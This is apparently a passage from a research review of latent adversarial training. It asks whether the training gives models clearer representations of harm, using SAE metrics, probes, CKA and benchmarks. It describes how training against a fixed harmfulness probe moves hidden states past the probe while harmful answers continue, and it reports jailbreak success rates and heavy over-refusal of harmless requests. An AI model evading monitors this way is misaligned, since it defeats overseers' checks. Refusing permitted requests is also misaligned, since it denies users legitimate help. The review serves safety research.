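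The FineWeb pair is the more valuable replication because the six robust models in the sweep all share one ordinary control. If that control had an unusually large circuit, it would affect every comparison in the same way.

Among the six attacked models in the sweep, the number of active features fell steadily from 1,483 in the least robust to 1,182 in the most robust. Reconstruction error showed no such trend, and its lowest and highest values, 1.124 and 1.143, came from two models with almost identical robustness. All six had a lower error than the ordinary copy, so some exposure to attacks seems to matter. The experiment doesn't include a copy trained with random perturbations, which would show whether the attacks were needed at all.

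Circuit measurements can also be unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on GPT-2 Small and two larger models, using resampled prompts, paraphrases and different settings. Small changes often produced very different circuits. They recommend repeating the search on many resampled sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary. Elimadi ran only one search per model, on 200 prompts. Méloux et al.'s warning applies most directly to which edges a circuit contains, but the circuit's size might be more stable. Resampling Elimadi's prompts would show whether the robust copy's drop at 4,000 edges is noise and how uncertain the reported sizes are.

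### From GPT-2 Small to LAT

It is hard to predict how these results would carry over to LAT. General training on a billion tokens leaves a lot of room for a model's representations to reorganise. LAT for safety usually involves much less training, on a narrow set of requests, and often penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless ones, so it may reorganise the representations less. But an attack on deeper layers acts directly on the states that researchers want to interpret.

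GPT-2 Small was never trained to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show how models represent refusal. Choosing between two names is also a narrow task with one correct answer, while recognising harm depends on context and knowledge of the world. A smaller circuit for names is therefore only weak evidence of a clearer concept of harm.

### Compressible features need not be meaningful

In Elimadi's experiment, no person or model judged what the features meant. In an earlier paper on toy networks, Elimadi lists it as an open question whether reducing superposition makes real models meaningfully more interpretable.

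Good SAE scores are not enough to show that a model's representations are easier to understand. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, then tried to use the description to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones. Features from the random models often scored about as well as those from the trained models, and the SAEs often reconstructed the random models' hidden states about as well.

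A random network has learned nothing about language, but its input still has structure. Each word has its own embedding, and any one word appears rarely, so a sparse dictionary can find features that respond to individual words. Heap and colleagues measured how specific each feature was by the entropy of its activation across tokens. A feature that responds only to "bomb" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

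Random and trained models were easier to tell apart at the smallest sizes, and GPT-2 Small is closer to that end of the range. Interpretability scores might therefore be more informative for Elimadi's models than for the 8-billion-parameter models used in much LAT research.

SAEs can also score well when the dictionary is partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Because the partly random SAEs score so close to the trained ones, a difference of a few per cent between an ordinary and a robust model is hard to interpret.

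The drop from 1,612 to 1,196 active features doesn't mean that the model used 26% fewer concepts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and compared the sets of active features before and after. The size of the change in these sets did not match how much the concept had changed for people.

Sparsity can make a model more robust without any change to its weights. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the hidden states at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction while the model ran. Across six models, the median success rate of GCG attacks fell from 55% to 19%. In Gemma-2 9B, attacks designed for the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time with the sparsest SAE, which had 11 active features per token, and 21.2% of the time with the densest, which had 310. The reconstruction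 may discard details that the attack depends on. Representations can therefore be both compressible and resistant to attack without the model having learned a better concept.

### Moving the states past a probe

Training against a probe gives an unusually clear example of a score improving while the representation stays the same. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, researchers took models without a working refusal mechanism and fine-tuned them so that a probe would stop detecting harm in their answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes in more detail experiments with the same method on Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed the refusal direction.

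The probe computes z = w·h + b for each token of the answer, and a positive z means harmful. The training loss is

max(0, 1 + z)

so it reaches zero once z is −1 or lower. A separate KL penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

When the researchers kept the probe fixed during training, its loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers, scoring above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. The hidden states for harmful and harmless answers had all moved in the same direction, until both groups lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

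Suppose harmful answers start with an average z of 2 and harmless ones with −2. Shifting every hidden state by 3 in the direction opposite to the unit vector w changes these averages to −1 and −5. The old probe now labels both groups harmless, but they are still 4 apart, and a new probe with its boundary at −3 separates them as well as before. The paper confirms this with new probes, measuring the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability stayed at 0.88 for Mistral after training and rose from 0.89 to 0.90 for Llama.

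When the researchers kept refitting the probe as the hidden states moved, the models gave far fewer harmful answers. The probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. New probes could still detect harmfulness about as well as in the original models, so their performance hardly distinguished the training that changed behaviour from the training that only evaded the probe.

The improved models' answers also did not show a clearer representation of harm. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled text, especially from Mistral. Removing refusal directions changed these models' StrongREJECT scores by at most 0.07, but raised standard Llama 3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The improved models' scores probably changed so little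 because the models hardly relied on refusal in the first place, so the small change is not evidence that they represent refusal better.

It is also unclear what the new probes detected. In one harmless recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the probe might be responding only to the word. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious requests often learn trigger words and patterns of instruction instead of harmful meaning, which explains why they do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The probes in the 2026 paper did work well on several other data sets, so they had probably learned more than a few words from their training data.

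### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have had people compare features from a model trained with LAT with those from an equivalent model trained without it. The experiment would need three copies of one chat model, trained the same way except that one gets no perturbations, one gets random perturbations and one gets LAT.

Researchers would then train several SAEs on each copy, because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that different random seeds produce different dictionaries, and that features that appear with several seeds are easier to explain on average. They would also train an SAE on a copy with random weights, to see what score the method gives when there is nothing meaningful to find.

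#### Blind ratings

Image research offers a good design for the ratings. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly or weakly activated one unit of a network, then asked them which of two new images activated the unit more. This tests whether people can predict what the unit does, not just whether they can think of a plausible description.

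The nine networks included an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. People did substantially better on the adversarially trained network when the example images were synthetic. With natural photographs, they were right about 80% of the time for all the networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. In a test on language models, people would read real passages, which correspond to the natural photographs, so the image results give little reason to expect a large benefit from LAT.

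For language models, readers would see passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, without knowing which copy of the model the feature came from. They would then choose which of two new passages activates it more. Some of the new passages should activate the feature only moderately, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did much worse when the examples they chose between were less extreme. Readers should not see automatic labels, which can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that detected Italian subjects almost perfectly but had an automatic label about the names of researchers.

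Testing more features improves the precision of a comparison between two models more than adding readers per feature does. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 units per network with 30 people each. With those numbers, if readers averaged 80% correct and the features' true scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two models would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Unlimited readers would reduce that margin only to 4.5 points, while four times as many features would reduce it to about 2.5.

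Automatic scores could extend the test to more features, provided they clearly distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAE features for images with concepts that people had labelled, and only some of the metrics it tested passed this check.

#### Selectivity and transfer between languages

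A feature can be easy to interpret without representing the right concept. A feature that responds to the word "kill" would be easy to predict, but it would respond to "how do I kill a Python process?" as it does to a threat. Researchers should test features on harmless requests that contain alarming words and on harmful requests that avoid them. Reporting the token entropy would help identify features tied to single words.

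When researchers remove features to see what else changes, they can compare the results fairly only if the edits have equally strong effects. If one edit lowers refusals by 10 points and another by 50, the weaker one will usually look more selective. They could adjust each edit until refusals fall by the same amount, then compare the damage to other answers.

For the language test, researchers would choose features using only English requests, then measure the features' activation and causal effect on translations of those requests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found a feature that activated on the English phrase "living room" but not on its French equivalent. A feature for harmful requests with the same limitation would be tied to English wording. A multilingual model may already share features between languages, so only an improvement over the copies without LAT would be evidence that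 LAT helped.

The tests could give conflicting results. For example, LAT might tie features more closely to particular words, which would make them easier for readers to predict and raise their ratings but reduce transfer between languages. A better representation of harm should improve transfer and selectivity without making the features harder to read.

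## Checking what else the training changed

LAT adjusts weights that a model uses for everything it does, so training aimed at refusal can also affect arithmetic, writing or the handling of harmless requests. These side effects are also evidence of how the representations changed. If LAT only gave the model a better concept of harm, the model should process unrelated text much as it did before. Broad changes would suggest that training altered the whole model, and refusal along with it.

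### Benchmarks and long answers

The usual check is to run standard tests before and after training. Sheshadri and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, all did this for Llama 3 8B. Yu and colleagues tested the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, and Le and colleagues probably did too. MMLU scores are percentages and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. The last column gives the percentage of safe requests that the model answered, with a different set of requests in each study:

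| Study | MMLU | MT-Bench | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 63.8 → 61.3 | 8.39 → 8.29 | 100 → 99.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | 65.9 → 63.8 | 7.24 → 6.54 | 97.2 → 98.0 |
| Le and colleagues | 63.0 → 61.3 | 7.94 → 7.63 | 99 → 92 |

The studies found similar falls in MMLU, of about two points, but different falls in the quality of open-ended answers. On MT-Bench, the smallest fall was 0.1 points, which is within the standard error, and the largest was 0.7. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since Sheshadri and colleagues used a single-turn version of the test and Yu and colleagues used a different judge model. Refusal training without an attacker also lowered Yu and colleagues' score, to 6.85, so the perturbations may account for less than half of the 0.7-point fall. But that control used different training data, so the comparison is rough.

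The damage looks much greater on a test that requires long answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Le and colleagues found that LAT lowered Llama 3's score from 75.4% to 45.8%. An arithmetic solution can fail at any step, whereas an MMLU question needs only one correct letter. A 6% chance of a new mistake at each of eight steps would lower a score of 75.4% to about 46%. Assogba and colleagues also found that LAT harmed their Llama model's ability to follow instructions far more than its MMLU score. A small loss on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that other abilities are intact.

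Le and colleagues report that LAT cut the share of harmless requests that Llama 2 answered from 78% to 13%. The Llama 2 model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained with LAT answered 96.2% of the harmless requests they gave it. The two groups used different requests and perhaps different training, so it is unclear how much LAT reduces the share that Llama 2 answers.

In unlearning, most of the loss of general ability seems to come from the unlearning method rather than from LAT. Zephyr-7B scored 39.5% on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, before unlearning, 35.8% after RMU, and 30.2% after gradient ascent. Adding LAT lowered the RMU score to 33.7% but raised the gradient ascent score to 32.1%.

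### Harmless requests that look harmful

General benchmarks are poor at detecting excessive refusal, because even an overcautious model usually answers exam questions. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 trained with R2D2 refused only 14 of 5,700 MMLU questions, yet its compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky, fell from 97.2% to 90.2%. LAT did not lower XSTest compliance.

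Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, tested Llama 3 on 130 requests from OR-Bench, another set of this kind. The model refused 10.0% of them before training, 18.6% after refusal training, 29.2% after ReFAT, 37.2% after untargeted LAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT. Le and colleagues found that their LAT model refused 99.6% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard.

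The choice of requests probably explains much of this conflict. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,000 requests selected because widely used models wrongly refuse them, so many must lie close to the boundary between answering and refusing. A small shift in that boundary can turn answers to these requests into refusals without affecting clearly safe requests. OR-Bench also counts a response as a refusal if the model declines but offers an alternative, which Sheshadri and colleagues' search for standard refusal phrases could miss. The high compliance rates therefore show that LAT models still answer clearly safe requests, but not that they distinguish harmful requests from those that only appear harmful as well as before.

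Yi and colleagues propose a remedy called LATPC. Its training resembles ReFAT, but subtracts only those coordinates of the refusal direction that vary least between pairs of requests. By itself, this training raised Llama 3's refusal rate on the OR-Bench requests to 52.3%. The correction comes later, while the model runs. At each layer, a linear classifier with weights w and offset b estimates the probability that a request is a harmless one that looks harmful. If the probability exceeds a small limit P₀, the method moves the hidden state h just far enough to bring it down to P₀:

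h′ = h + [ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·h − b] · w/‖w‖²

For example, with w = (3, 4), b = 0, h = (1, 1) and P₀ = 0.01, the classifier's score has to fall from 7 to −4.6, which requires moving h a distance of 2.3.

It is unclear how well this works. The main results give a refusal rate of 26.2% with the correction, but the ablation study gives 36.2%. Only the higher figure matches the reported improvement of 16.1 points. At 36.2%, LATPC would refuse about as many safe requests as untargeted LAT and more than ReFAT. The training data also included other OR-Bench requests, which should have helped on this test.

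Yi and colleagues train the classifier only on harmless requests, so the correction might also move the hidden states of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones. This would fit the results for Mistral-7B, where the correction lowered the refusal rate on safe requests from 83.1% to 45.0% but raised the success rate of an adaptive jailbreak from 10.7% to 26.4%. In Llama 3, however, it lowered that jailbreak's success rate from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is hard to explain if the correction only makes requests look safer. Even when the correction works, it compensates for training's effect on the hidden states without changing the trained weights.

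### Comparing two models on ordinary text

Researchers can detect smaller changes by giving both models the same harmless text and comparing their predictions at every token. If the original model gives token *k* probability pₖ and the trained model gives it qₖ, then

KL divergence = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

With two possible tokens, a change from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.04 nats. Averages can hide important changes. One token with a divergence of 5 among 999 unchanged ones gives an average of 0.005, yet that token might be the first word of an answer and determine whether the model refuses. Sheshadri and colleagues penalised this divergence directly when training Llama 3 on ordinary conversations, so researchers should also measure it on text unlike the training data.

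Outputs can stay the same while hidden states change, so the states need their own comparison. The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between the original and trained models' hidden states for the same text at the same layer. A rotation of the whole space can reduce this similarity to zero even though the hidden states of different texts keep the same relations to each other.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem. At one layer, subtract the average hidden state, then let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the original model's states for texts *i* and *j*, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the trained model. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables of dot products:

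CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

As *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) explains, rotating the space or scaling all the states equally leaves CKA unchanged, so a low value is strong evidence that the relations between texts have changed. A high value is much less informative, for several reasons:

- CKA can't detect enlarged hidden states, so researchers have to report their lengths separately.
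- Directions with high variance dominate the result. If states have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, erasing the weaker direction completely leaves CKA above 0.9999.
- Small samples inflate it. With 300 texts and 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated sets of states that vary equally in every direction would score about 0.93.

Ordinary fine-tuning provides a baseline for judging drift after LAT. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) used CKA to compare fine-tuned copies of one model at layer 5 on 100 samples of web text, and their representations remained extremely similar for up to 800 steps. But CKA also tended to be high between independently trained models, so a high score would not show that LAT had changed little. In *SliceFine* (2025), drift depended on the task. Some kinds of fine-tuning changed the upper layers considerably, while others hardly changed them.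 Drift after LAT is therefore hard to interpret without the unperturbed control.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) offers a useful design for a study of LAT. At each layer, it compares a model before and after fine-tuning on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then computes

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that the representations of harmful prompts changed more than those of harmless prompts. After LAT, a high ratio with little change on harmless prompts would suggest a selective effect. The ratio alone is not enough, because changes of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.2.

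Nobody appears to have published such a layer-by-layer comparison for a LAT model on ordinary text, although a brief search could have missed one. The closest evidence comes from Yi and colleagues, who examined hidden states before and after their ReFAT-like training. Before training, harmless requests that look harmful clustered with other harmless requests. Afterwards, they lay between the harmless and harmful groups. This fits the rise in mistaken refusals. It also suggests that the model's concept of harm got worse, with the model relying more on whether a request looks harmful. But these requests are close to what the training targeted, so their movement doesn't show whether the representation of recipes or arithmetic changed too.

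### Broken output and weaker number comparison

When Abbas and colleagues ablated refusal directions computed at layers 2 to 4, their LAT model gave invalid responses, which may be a sign that the training caused wider changes. At layers 2 and 3, every response was invalid. The attacker had perturbed layer 4 during training, which might explain the result there, but Abbas and colleagues had no explanation for layers 2 and 3.

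Those layers help produce the state that the attacker perturbs, so training could easily have changed them. For example, they might have learned to produce larger states.

The ablation itself could also be the cause. Harmful and harmless requests overlapped more in this model's early layers. When the true difference between two averages is small, the measured difference is mostly sampling noise, which is greatest along the directions where hidden states vary most. Removing such a direction could damage how the model processes any text.

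Another possible cause is that ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, but harmless requests may not average near zero, as Yu and colleagues found in Llama 3. If harmless requests average 20 along a direction and harmful ones average 21, ablation removes 21 units to erase a difference of 1. Abbas and colleagues could test this by setting the component to its harmless average instead. If the responses became valid again, the anomaly would be weak evidence about what LAT did to refusal.

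Adversarially training GPT-2 Small weakened one ability but left another almost intact. All seven of Elimadi's models remained almost perfect at choosing between two names, but the more robust models were generally worse at completing a range of years with a year later than the first. The score on this second task is the probability the model gives to valid years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. It was 0.671 for the ordinary copy and 0.442 for the most robust one.

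Part of this contrast may come from the scoring. Accuracy on names depends only on which name is more likely, so it can stay near 100% even if the model becomes much less confident, whereas the score for years depends directly on confidence. If the probability of valid years fell from 0.70 to 0.47 while that of invalid years stayed at 0.03, the score would drop by almost the same amount, even though the model had only moved probability to words that aren't years. Reporting both measures for each task would show whether the model had become worse at comparing numbers or just less certain.

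### Training on personality statements

LAT can also greatly change a model's behavior on subjects missing from its training data. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 66 statements from a public collection of personality questions, such as "I insult people". The attacker perturbed the embeddings and four layers to make the model agree with each statement, and the trainer taught it to disagree. After 30 steps, harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak almost never succeeded, and benchmark scores barely fell. On Mistral-7B, eight steps reduced the success rate of GCG from 78% to 3%, and that of plain harmful requests from 79% to 33%.

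The team suggests that representations of personality share structure with those of harm avoidance, so making one robust also protects the other. This would be a striking example of a concept-like representation, since it would connect descriptions of character with requests for dangerous information. But there is a simpler possible explanation: all 66 training statements had the same correct answer, so the model could achieve a low loss by learning to object to whatever it read. The pool of statements included "I leave my belongings around" and "I often feel blue", and rejecting these has little to do with avoiding harm.

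Merzouk and colleagues checked whether the model had simply become more likely to refuse. On OR-Bench-Hard, the original model refused 53% of the harmless requests, the personality-trained model 66% and a LAT model of comparable safety 99%. Indiscriminate refusal therefore can't explain the whole effect. This result may not hold for other models. Le and colleagues trained Llama 3 to agree with 45 positive statements and disagree with 21 negative ones. The trained model refused 97.3% of such harmless requests, almost as many as their LAT model. They give no figure for the original Llama 3, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to these refusals.

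Merzouk and colleagues tested the role of the statements' meaning more directly by reversing the correct answers, shuffling them, or using traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. All these versions eventually made harmful answers rare, but they severely reduced general ability. When each version had reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 5%, the model trained on the original statements scored at least 19% higher than the others on a short form of MMLU. Training on the right traits was therefore not needed to reduce harmful answers, but it preserved much more of the model's general ability.

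Le and colleagues' version with reversed answers had mixed effects on jailbreaks. The success rate of TAP, which searches through many rewordings of a request, rose from 26% to 38%, while PAIR's fell from 25% to 3% and GCG's from 27% to 20%. If resistance came from a shared concept of good character, teaching a model to endorse bad traits should have raised all three rates. A general shift toward caution or disagreement fits the results better, though relevant statements had smaller drawbacks, which suggests that their content also matters.

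Merzouk and colleagues say that explaining their results would require evidence from hidden states, and suggest comparing the direction for disagreement with the refusal direction. A high similarity would be hard to interpret, because "I do not agree" and "I cannot help" are both negative and begin with the same word. A better control would be to train another copy of the model to disagree with 66 neutral statements, such as "I own a bicycle". If that copy resisted harmful requests equally well and kept its other abilities, the meaning of the personality statements would have contributed little.
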